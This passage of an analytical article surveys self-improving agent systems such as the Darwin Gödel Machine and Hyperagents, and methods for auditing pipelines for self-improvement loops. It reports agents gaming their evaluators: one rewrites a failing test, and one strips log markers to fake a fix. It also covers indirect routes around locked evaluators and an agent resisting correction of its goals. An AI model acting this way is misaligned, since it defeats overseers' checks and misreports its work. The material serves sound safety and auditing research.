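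That second comparison is a little unfair to self-editing, because removing the archive also removes selection by score, so a harmful edit stays in place if it is the latest. The greedy version restores selection by score and does much better, but it still scores about ten points below the full DGM on SWE-bench. Choosing parents by score therefore probably accounts for a good part of the archive's apparent benefit, and building on weaker agents for the rest.

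The DGM paper assumes that agents with better benchmark scores are also better at editing themselves. Some direct evidence supports this. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. But the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did edit themselves, so self-editing alone doesn't explain the difference.

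These comparisons also used unequal budgets. The ablations without self-improvement and without an archive ran for as many iterations as the full DGM, but each cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full run. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Differences of ten points are probably real, but the gap between 39.0% and 39.7% is too small to tell us much.

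The paper also says that the improvements carry over to other models, but the evidence is mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by little more than one point when run with two Claude models. Much of the Polyglot gain therefore seems specific to o3-mini.

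The DGM's subtitle describes it as "open-ended", which in this literature refers to a search that keeps many different candidates as possible starting points. The DGM is still bounded in Chen and colleagues' terms, because its agents can't edit the benchmark, the archive or the selection rule, although they do rewrite the code they use to edit themselves.

### Hyperagents: an editable editor

The DGM's reliance on coding limits where it can work. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code, but there is no particular reason to expect this from improvement at writing poetry. The DGM also diagnoses failures with a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding tasks.

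In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the system edit the procedure that proposes changes. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the job that the benchmark scores, such as reviewing a paper. The meta agent edits the program, and it can edit itself because it is part of that program. Its initial instructions amount to one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of iterations remaining.

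The surrounding evolution loop is largely the same as the DGM's. One change is that the selection rule uses the average score of the three best agents as its midpoint, instead of a fixed 0.5. The old rule would give agents scoring 90% and 95% almost equal weight as parents, while the new rule keeps distinguishing between the leaders as scores rise. The new rule also depends on how well the best agents score, and in the three-agent example it would make A and C about equally likely to be selected, at 18% each.

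The researchers ran each method five times with frozen language models and reported medians. On coding, 80 iterations raised the score on the Polyglot sample from 14.0% to 34.0%, and on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. The paper calls this comparable to the original DGM, which reached 38.0% and 30.7%. The editable procedure brought no visible advantage on coding, but it achieved most of the DGM's performance without a purpose-built diagnosis step.

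The other two tasks were meant to be harder for the DGM. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula used to score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write a reward for getting the robot's torso as high as possible. Both tasks were part of the same 100-iteration runs. The table gives test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

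| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
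| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM and both ablations on each task. Its lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant, but the result is still useful because someone had to customise that DGM. On the robot task, Hyperagents nearly always produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised DGM often produced rewards that made it stand as tall as it could.

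The rise in paper review scores from 0.0 to 0.710 is less dramatic than it looks. A coin toss would get about half of all accept-or-reject decisions right. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning to do so. The two ablations probably scored zero for the same reason. If so, the paper review ablations mainly show that an editable meta agent and an archive helped the system learn the format, and give less evidence of how much these components helped afterwards. The robot results are better evidence of that, though their intervals are wide.

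Five runs are also few for the paper's significance test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched pairs. With five pairs, the exact two-sided version can't give a *p*-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. If the researchers compared the runs as five pairs, the reported *p* < 0.05 depends on a one-sided test or an approximation.

The logs contain examples of hyperagents improving the process they use to improve themselves. Some wrote a tool that recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Some also kept notes. In one run, a version of the paper reviewer had become so lenient that it accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent noted that an earlier change had overcorrected, and it planned clearer grounds for rejection. No one had programmed the tracker or the notes, and both affected later edits.

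### What stayed fixed

According to an appendix to *Hyperagents*, the system could change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, as well as how often it called the language model. It could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the total number of iterations. Parent selection was also fixed, except in one preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues say they set these limits for safety, to keep runs comparable and to prevent evaluation gaming.

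Hyperagents is bounded, like STOP, because its evaluator is fixed, even though it edits more of the improvement process than the DGM does. A fixed evaluator doesn't prevent objective hacking, since an agent can still score well on a benchmark without solving the underlying problem.

The design rests on the idea that a system that improves its own improvement procedure could speed up as it goes, but the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". To test whether gains accumulate, they ran the system for 200 iterations on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Runs that started with hyperagents from the earlier tasks reached 0.640, while runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference was not significant. The evidence that evolved meta agents are useful on a new task, which the researchers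 measured with imp@k, is stronger than the evidence that their advantage keeps growing.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

A variant from August 2026 changes the information used for each edit. The DGM bases an edit on a single failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that this wastes most of the archive, which also records how the same agent did on other tasks and how other agents did on the same task. Their system adds two kinds of edit. One compares an agent's behaviour on two tasks to tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. The other compares the agent with one from a different line of descent that tried the same task. This second kind resembles crossbreeding, but the agent writes its own version of something useful in the other's behaviour instead of the system splicing the two programs together.

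The comparison system was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier variant that chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. Each system had 200 task evaluations and produced 24 new agents, using the same open-weight model. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley version 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the scores in the same order were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%.

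The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to three tasks. The Polyglot lead is much larger, but the ablations suggest that these scores are noisy. Without crossbreeding, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley system, even though it could make one more kind of edit than the Huxley system. Liu and colleagues list the small number of independent runs and the 60-task samples as limitations. The results on other benchmarks are more encouraging. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 26.7% of a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley system's agent.

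## When a system can change its own evaluation criteria

If the maintenance agent's rounding fix on Monday had been wrong, a product test could have failed and stopped it. No test could stop Thursday's edit in that way, because the agent was rewriting the test and so changing what counts as a failure.

A weakened test can also let in more faults than a single bad patch to the invoicing code would introduce, because the test applies to every later patch. Rollback is less useful too, since a company normally rolls back when results get visibly worse, and a weaker test makes them look better. Scores from before and after the edit no longer measure the same thing, even if they appear on the same chart.

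Some test edits are necessary, though. Suppose an engineer had written the tests when the product already had the rounding error, so they checked for the wrong totals. Monday's correct fix would then have failed, and the right response would have been to change the test. The gate can't distinguish that edit from Thursday's, because in both cases a test fails, the agent rewrites it, and it passes.

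### Direct edits and indirect influence

A direct edit changes part of the evaluator itself, such as its tests, pass thresholds or the instructions of a model that acts as judge. Indirect influence changes what the evaluator works with but leaves the evaluator unchanged. The table extends the invoicing example to show both.

| Route | Example | Would locking the evaluator's files stop it? |
|---|---|---|
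| Rewriting a test | Thursday's edit | Yes |
| Lowering a threshold | The gate accepts 29 solved jobs where it used to require 31 | Yes |
| Rewriting a judge's prompt | A model that reviews patches no longer looks for missing error handling | Yes |
| Choosing the tasks | The company turns finished jobs into new test jobs, and the agent has been picking easy bugs | No |
| Supplying the judge's training data | The company trains a review model on merged patches, most of which the agent wrote | No |
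| Changing the evidence | The agent's tools stop logging the errors that the tests look for | No |

A case similar to the one in the last row occurred with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can edit their own code but not their evaluator. In a preliminary safety experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to look for ways to stop agents from hallucinating tool use, meaning that they claimed to have used tools they had never run. The checking functions relied on markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a high score by removing the markers instead of fixing the problem. Such objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions.

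Hiding the checks therefore seems to help, but the agent's code still produced the logs, so editing that code could change the score even if the evaluator stayed the same.

### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument mathematically and identifies conditions under which it fails.

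In their model, the agent makes two choices at every step. It picks an action in the world and the utility function that it will have from the next step on. (Picking the same function again means no modification.) Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. The value of a choice is roughly:

value = utility of the next outcome + γ × value of what follows

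The paper compares three agents that fill in this formula differently. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current function, but predicts its future actions as if modifying itself would not affect them. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but correctly predicts that after a modification it will act on the new function.

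In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface for a reward, and a bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that γ is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.6 per move, and an agent with nothing to gain from winning earns 0.1.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Result |
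|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so may replace it by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because it counts a utility of 1, the maximum any function can give, at every future step. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the current move and 0.1 for each later one because its utility still depends on the chess.

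Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. They show that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts later will perform equally well by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but these rewrites are essentially harmless.

This depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to know which of its actions would modify it and what the consequences would be. Its utility functions and its beliefs about the world can't depend on which modifications it has made. The theorem also covers only situations the agent actually reaches, and it covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent might therefore still tamper with the program that reports who won, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent tampered with its logs.

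Keeping the original goals can also be a problem. If the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

Today's coding agents don't calculate values this way, so we can't use the theorems to predict what one would do if it were allowed to edit its tests. The theorems are more useful for thinking about gates. The invoicing company's gate scores each change with the tests that arrive in the same pull request, which is the hedonistic rule. It could instead use the tests from before the change, as a realistic agent would. That would have stopped Thursday's edit, but it would also reject a correct rounding fix whenever the old tests expected the wrong totals. Someone or something outside the loop would still have to correct the tests, which is one of the arguments for human review.

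### How good the evaluator was to begin with

Protecting an evaluator preserves only the reliability it already had. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels, from most to least reliable:

1. **Formal verifiers**, such as proof checkers, are sound by construction, so a loop can use one indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.
2. **Execution feedback**, from tests or compilers, is reliable but incomplete, because code can pass every test and still be wrong.
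3. **Learned judges**, including language models that grade answers, are limited by their own competence, and a system can learn to please them.
4. **Intrinsic signals**, such as a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers, are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Evaluators lower on the list are less reliable but work for a wider range of tasks. Few things a company wants from software come with a formal proof, while a model can report its confidence about anything. Chen and colleagues find that the most convincing self-improvement results tend to use evaluators near the top, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

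Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide some quantitative support in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They counted 55 improvement loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how people check work there, from running tests (rung 1) to applying an expert's rubric where no correct answer exists (rung 5). All but two of the loops were on the first three rungs. Fields with harder checks had fewer loops, even after the researchers controlled for how capable models were in each field (a partial correlation of −0.67). The counts reflect where researchers have built loops, which may differ from where loops can work, since experiments whose results are easy to check are also easier to run and publish.

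The ranking assumes that someone has already chosen the right target. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but an agent that also chooses the theorem can prove something true but useless.

Chen and colleagues base the bottom of the ranking partly on an experiment in DeVilling's *The Mirror Loop* (2025). Three small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered questions and then tried to improve their answers for ten rounds. The experiment included 144 such sequences, covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the models had only their previous answer to work from. In the other half, they also received one outside check, such as a verified calculation, in round three.

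Without the check, the average change in the models' answers per round, measured by edit distance (how much of the text differs), fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were not simply settling on correct answers. With the check, the amount of change rose by 28% between the second round and the fourth.

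The reported rebound is in edit distance, which measures how much a model rewrites, not how accurate its answer is. A model that has just received new information will probably rewrite more whether or not its answer gets better. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that one outside check separates a loop that improves from one that repeats itself therefore goes further than the data. The experiment was also run by a single author, on models from 2024. It is decent evidence that self-critique alone produced little improvement in these models, and weaker evidence about how much outside checking a loop needs.

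### Four ways a loop can go wrong

Chen and colleagues describe four failure modes. One is the self-confirming loop, in which the model that produces the answers also judges them, so its answers and judgments share the same errors. They cite work in which rewards based on a model's confidence over-rewarded confident mistakes. Training then reinforces the errors that the model is most confident about.

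Collapse happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. The model first loses the rare cases in the original data, and then the rest of its output gets worse too. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, because mixing in real data can prevent it and practical systems usually include some. Nobody has worked out how little real data is enough to prevent collapse.

A model that sets its own problems can settle on a narrow range that earns the reward, leaving the model that solves them with little new to learn. This diversity collapse is the "choosing the tasks" route from the earlier table, and it can happen without the model trying to cheat.

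The fourth is frame lock-in, where a loop works well by its own standards but the objective is no longer worth pursuing. For example, the maintenance agent might get steadily better at repairing a data-import tool that customers have stopped using. The tests are sound, the repairs are real, and nothing in the repository shows that the work is pointless.

Chen and colleagues argue that a loop can detect the other three from quantities it already tracks, but that detecting frame lock-in requires a view from outside the loop's own criteria. I think they are too optimistic about self-confirming loops, because records of a model's confidence can't show that it was wrong without correct answers from another source. Their point about frame lock-in seems right, though the direct evidence is thin. The closest case they cite is a study in which records of earlier failures helped research agents work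 faster but sometimes kept them from trying a different approach.

### A loop that stopped trusting its own metric

The best counter-evidence comes from a system at Amazon that detected that its own metric had become misleading. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had the system run the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model, which is the training that follows initial training on large amounts of text. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different training recipes, and a "meta agent" used the results to write the search policy for the next round. No person intervened between the initial setup and the final submission.

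The system had two scores to go by, an internal development score and one from the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition run by NVIDIA.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the agents raised the development score sharply, mostly by improving accuracy on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the system then gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the development score on them fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse.

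The meta agent responded by changing the search policy. It asked for recipes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, for instance by rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries. The best human submission scored 0.87.

The system changed its own criteria, probably for the better, but people had made this much easier in advance. The meta agent worked under a fixed set of instructions that it could read but not edit, which the researchers call a constitution. The constitution already made the leaderboard score authoritative and required the meta agent to treat a gap between that score and the development score as a signal. The system therefore worked out that its development score had stopped being useful, but it didn't have to work out which score to trust.

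The evidence for the benefit is also limited. The last round gained one point on the leaderboard, in a single campaign that nobody has replicated. The system consulted the public leaderboard in every round, so by the end that score was also guiding the search and was no longer a fully independent check. Shi and colleagues present the episode as discovery. That seems fair for the decoupling itself, but the episode doesn't show that a loop can escape frame lock-in, because the system never had reason to evaluate whether the competition was worth winning.

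### Evaluators that evolve with the system

If a fixed evaluator stops being useful, one response is to improve it alongside the agents. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent versions of this idea in 2026. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) has the most developed design of these. It builds on the same line of evolution loops as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its population includes evaluators as well as agents that do the tasks.

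The system divides a run into epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that depend on it. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that humans have graded. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never mixes results from two standards.

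To compare evaluators, the system uses a cautious estimate of each one's success rate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. An evaluator with 8 correct answers out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 75 out of 100 gets about 0.67, so a short lucky streak is unlikely to win. The paper also bounds the damage from a mistaken replacement. If *Q* is an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and every estimate is within η of it, then choosing the highest estimate guarantees:

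*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to two points, a replacement can't cost more than four. The guarantee applies only to performance on the anchor.

The case for this approach is strongest where a fixed evaluator has a known bias. In the paper-writing experiment, a reviewer from the comparison system, which keeps its evaluators fixed, accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted roughly 30% of each kind.

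The correction made the new reviewer much stricter than the human decisions in the human dataset, where half of the papers had been accepted. Its accuracy on that dataset was 80%, lower than the lenient reviewer's. The method also assumes that those AI-written papers should be rejected. If a writing agent produced a good paper and the old reviewer rightly accepted it, the new reviewer would still be rewarded for rejecting it.

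The gains for the agents are real in places but smaller than the headline figures suggest:

- **Coding:** On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the comparison system. The evolved coders' scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the difference may be only two tasks.
- **Paper writing:** At similar cost, average acceptance by a panel of four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 38.8%. All four reviewers accepted more papers, but one was the system's own, and no human judged the results.
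- **Proof writing:** The best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the Red Queen grader on the panel, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

In the proof result, the lead disappears when only outside graders' scores count, which illustrates the main worry about evaluators that evolve with the agents they score. Chen and colleagues ask whether co-evolution escapes the self-confirming loop "or merely gives it a second story". The fixed anchor is the main reason to think it might escape. The anchor also keeps the Red Queen Gödel Machine bounded under their definition, because the system can replace its evaluators but can't edit the answers that decide which one wins. If the anchor is biased or out of date, better evaluators will reproduce its faults more accurately.

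### Self-improvement without task evaluation

Another proposal is to remove the score. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without testing the new versions on any coding tasks during the run. Each generation has four steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes several improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
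2. The system implements each proposal separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. Automatic checks discard versions that don't run, lack a required interface or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model compares the remaining versions and decides which of their mechanisms work together, overlap or conflict. It then writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones.

The new agent replaces the parent only if it passes a stricter set of checks, including short trials of its tool calls and main workflow.

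With ELITE, the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, so ELITE came within about two tasks of both. It was also 8.8 times faster than the first and 3.2 times faster than the second. Its loop contains no benchmark score for agents to hack or overfit.

The name "evaluation-free" is slightly misleading. ELITE still has an evaluator in the sense used here, since something decides which changes survive. Part of it is the automatic checks, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed the filtering. The rest is the model's own opinion of which mechanisms are worth keeping. The result is surprising because that opinion belongs near the bottom of Chen and colleagues' ranking. One possible explanation is that language models already know a lot about how good coding agents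 work, and ELITE gives them an organised way to apply it. If so, the gains should shrink once that knowledge runs out, and the method may do worse in fields where models know less about good design.

The researchers also needed SWE-bench Pro to find out that ELITE had worked. A company that used the method without a later test would know that its new agent runs, but not whether it is better than the old one. This also matters for safety, because an edit that removed a permission check could pass every automatic check as long as the agent still ran and kept its required interfaces. The only safeguard left would be the judgment of the model that wrote the edit.

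## Finding a loop inside one pipeline

The engineer at the invoicing company can see in her Friday morning summary that the maintenance agent changed a test, but not whether the change belongs to a loop. To apply the four-condition test, she needs to know which parts of the pipeline affect which others. Permissions show what each part could change, records of past runs show what it did change, and an experiment can show whether a change affected later changes.

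### Drawing the write-access graph

An auditor (anyone who checks a pipeline for loops) would normally start with the permissions, because they are available before the pipeline first runs. The auditor draws a graph with a point for every file or folder and for everything that acts on them, such as the agent and the gate. An arrow from one point to another means that the first can change what the second contains or does. A cycle is a route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point.

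In the maintenance pipeline, five arrows are enough to show two cycles:

| Arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| Agent → gate | The agent sends its edits to the gate as pull requests |
| Gate → `agent/tools/` | The gate merges edits to the agent's scripts if the checks pass |
| `agent/tools/` → agent | The agent uses the merged scripts from its next run |
| Gate → `tests/` | The gate merges edits to the product tests on the same terms |
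| `tests/` → gate | The gate runs these tests on every pull request |

The cycle through the harness goes from the agent to the gate, then to `agent/tools/` and back to the agent. Tuesday's search script completed this cycle once. The cycle through the tests is shorter, from the gate to `tests/` and back. After Thursday's edit merged, the gate applied the rewritten test to every later pull request, including any that changed the tests again.

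The company can break each cycle by removing one permission. If the agent can't edit `agent/tools/`, the gate has no such edits to merge, and the arrow from the gate to that folder disappears. The scripts still affect the agent, but it no longer affects them. Making `tests/` read-only for the agent breaks the other cycle in the same way. The company needs both fixes because each leaves the other cycle intact.

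The graph also needs redrawing after each fix, because other cycles may remain. `agent/prompt.md` forms the same kind of cycle as `agent/tools/`, so an agent that can't edit its search script could write better search instructions into its prompt instead. Locking the whole `agent/` folder would remove all these cycles, but it would also stop the agent from writing its nightly notes.

Some fixes only appear to break a cycle. The company could have the gate use the tests from before each change, which would have stopped Thursday's edit. But the agent could then loosen a test one night without touching the product. The old tests would still pass because the product hadn't changed, so the edit would merge, and the gate would use the looser test the next night. The arrow from the gate to `tests/` is still there, but an edit to the tests now takes effect one merge later.

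*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with this kind of boundary built in. A fixed core, the kernel, rejects any self-edit that touches a file outside a list of permitted paths, changes even a byte of the kernel's own files, or alters more than 12 files. An auditor can read much of the graph from the list of permitted paths. The list includes the meta agent's instructions, so the graph has a cycle through them. The kernel also does the grading, so no permitted edit can rewrite the grader.

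### False alarms and gaps in the graph

A cycle in the graph isn't always a self-improvement loop. The agent creates a cycle when it writes to `agent/memory.md` and reads it back the next night, but without an evaluator the changes are only drift. A cycle may also depend on a permission that nobody has ever used. That false alarm is fairly easy to resolve by removing the permission.

Deciding what counts as an arrow is harder. A file should get an arrow only if the agent or the gate loads it as an instruction, a tool or a test. The agent also reads the product code every night, and that code affects what it does next. If everything the agent reads gets an arrow to the agent, every coding agent is in a cycle with the code it works on, and the graph can't distinguish self-improvement loops from ordinary coding.

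That rule can miss things. The agent could leave itself advice in a comment in `src/`, which would work like a note in its memory file. One of its scripts might also import a function from the product, so editing the product could change the agent's tools. An auditor can find the import by searching the code, but a list of permissions would not reveal the comment.

Cycles can also run through people. If the engineer rewrites `agent/prompt.md` after reading the agent's explanation of its failures, the agent has affected its own prompt without having permission to edit it. EURISKO worked largely this way, since its user did much of the evaluating, as Ren and colleagues note. In *Infinity Machine*, the operator's good or bad ratings of individual runs also feed back into the system. It therefore helps to draw the graph both with and without people. Any cycle that remains without them can run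 while nobody is checking.

Arrows that leave the company are the hardest to draw. If the supplier of the language model trains its next version on customers' logs, the maintenance agent's work would affect the model that later runs the agent, but the company might know only that its contract allows such training. Two companies whose agents use the same public collection of skills could also form a cycle that neither can see in its own repository.

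### Reading the run record

The run record shows whether a loop that is possible in the graph actually ran. Four features of the record are particularly useful, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| What the record contains | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent identifiers, with new versions branching from old ones | An archive that supplies parents | An engineer went back to an old version after a bug |
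| Scores stored with each version, and more children for high scorers | Selection by score | The team keeps scores for its reports and happened to build on good versions |
| Versions that go live moments after their scores arrive | Automatic promotion | A person approved the release in advance |
| Changes to prompts, tools or tests from the agent's account | The agent is editing its harness or evaluator | An engineer asked for those edits one at a time |

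A parent identifier is weak evidence of a loop by itself, because ordinary version control gives nearly every saved state a parent. The evidence is stronger if the system keeps choosing parents other than the latest version, and stronger still if a version's score predicts whether it is chosen.

The evidence for a self-improvement loop also has to connect one change to the next. In the maintenance pipeline, the record would need to show that the agent edited its search script on Tuesday, that the gate merged the edit because of the score, and that a later edit to the agent came from a run that used the new script. To show the last of these, the log has to record which version of the harness produced each change. Otherwise, the auditor has to guess from the dates how the edits are connected.

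The record should include rejected changes too. If it contains only the versions that survived, an auditor can't tell whether the pipeline selects among changes or accepts them all. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an improvement loop that logs every promotion and rejection as an event. The system can add events to the log but never alter old ones. The agent's state at any moment can be derived from the log, so an auditor can replay a run exactly.

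*The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies the same approach to self-modification. The agent's rules and behaviours are part of its logged state, so a change to them appears as an event, and a replay can show where the agent's behaviour began to differ. This design would make an auditor's work much easier, but the paper states that it neither presents nor measures a self-improving agent. It argues that the evidence would be available, and nobody has yet shown how well auditors would use it.

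*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested how well language models can read such records. The study planted harmful edits in recorded changes from three self-improving systems, each paired with a harmless edit at the same place. The better models caught most of the harmful edits but also flagged some harmless ones, and the weakest did little better than guessing. One of the models then reported tampering in published runs of all five systems it examined. Those real changes have no verified labels, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The systems were also already known to contain loops, so the study did not test whether models can tell if a pipeline contains one.

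Run records miss changes made outside them. The maintenance agent's notes go into a file without a pull request, so a search of merged changes would not find them. A supplier can also replace the model without changing the repository. A record may also make a process look more self-referential than it is. For example, a program that automatically updates third-party libraries might edit the agent's tools and merge its own pull requests every week. The agent may benefit from these updates, but it plays no part in producing them.

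### Scores that separate

An auditor without full access to the permissions or records may still be able to watch how the system behaves. One warning sign is that a score inside the loop keeps rising while a score outside it stays flat, as happened in the third round of A-Evolve-Training.

To see that pattern, the auditor needs a score the loop can't influence. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a method called SEAL that provides one. The agent submits a new version of itself along with its own tests. A separate audit then compares the new version with the current one on hidden examples, which don't overlap with the training data, the agent's tests or the final evaluation. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. Each verdict still reveals a little about the hidden examples, so a search might adapt to them over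 hundreds of rounds. An auditor who only wants to detect a loop can avoid this by withholding the verdict from the agent.

The two scores can also diverge because the outside test is too small to register a real gain, or because the system may already be close to the maximum score. Ordinary overfitting produces the same pattern, and it happens in training runs with no self-improvement loop. More importantly, a loop that works well raises both scores. Diverging scores are therefore a sign that optimisation is going wrong, and an auditor who relied on them to detect loops would miss the most successful ones.

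### Oscillation

Performance that swings back and forth is another possible sign of a loop. The clearest published case is Pythia, a system that rewrites its own prompts for finding symptoms in medical notes. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. One agent reads each note and decides whether the symptom is present. Other agents explain its mistakes, and a third group uses those explanations to rewrite its prompt.

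The researchers used 400 clinician-labelled notes, half to develop the prompts and half to validate them. They ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms: shortness of breath (in 23% of notes), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" associated with Long COVID (3%). They mainly measured sensitivity, meaning what share of the notes with a symptom the system detected.

For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0, reaching zero in rounds 3 and 6. Accuracy was still 95% to 97% in those rounds, because a system that always answers no is nearly always right about a rare symptom. Each attempt to reduce false positives made the system miss real cases, and the next attempt overcorrected. This happened even though Pythia had a form of rollback. If a new prompt scored worse than the last one on the development notes, the system went back to the earlier prompt and treated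 the failure as an example of what to avoid.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a "guiding agent" that told the system to change direction whenever it stopped improving. This reduced the oscillation on the development notes, where the brain fog score rose to 0.47, but the validation score fell to 0.00. Both are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's own summary from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes the oscillations as getting worse under the guiding agent, which doesn't match the paper. The second remedy was to let all seven rounds finish and then pick the prompt with the best development score. This avoided a collapse and gave a validation score of 0.25 for brain fog, though the prompt from round 2 would have scored 0.44.

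These results show that automatic improvement can be unstable, but the brain fog figures are rough. If 3% of the 200 validation notes mentioned it, only about six did, and each one moves sensitivity by about 17 points. Cagan and colleagues also write that rarer symptoms were more unstable, but the F1 scores don't follow that order. Between the first and last rounds, F1 fell by 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath, the most common of the three.

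Pythia is also a good example of a false alarm. The prompt that changes only classifies notes, and the agents that rewrite it keep the same instructions. Because the changed prompt doesn't help make the next change, the process fails the four-condition test for much the same reason as hyperparameter search. Any repeated correction based on too few examples can cause oscillation. A steady system may also contain a loop, particularly if its gate rejects every version that scores worse than the current one.

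### Drift from a baseline

Drift measures are meant to catch changes that are too gradual to notice from one version to the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a system's current answers with those of its first version. It has four components:

- **Semantic drift** is the distance between the meanings of the two answers. A model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the component is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. It is 0 for identical embeddings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.
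- **Lexical drift** is the difference in how often each word or word fragment appears, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.
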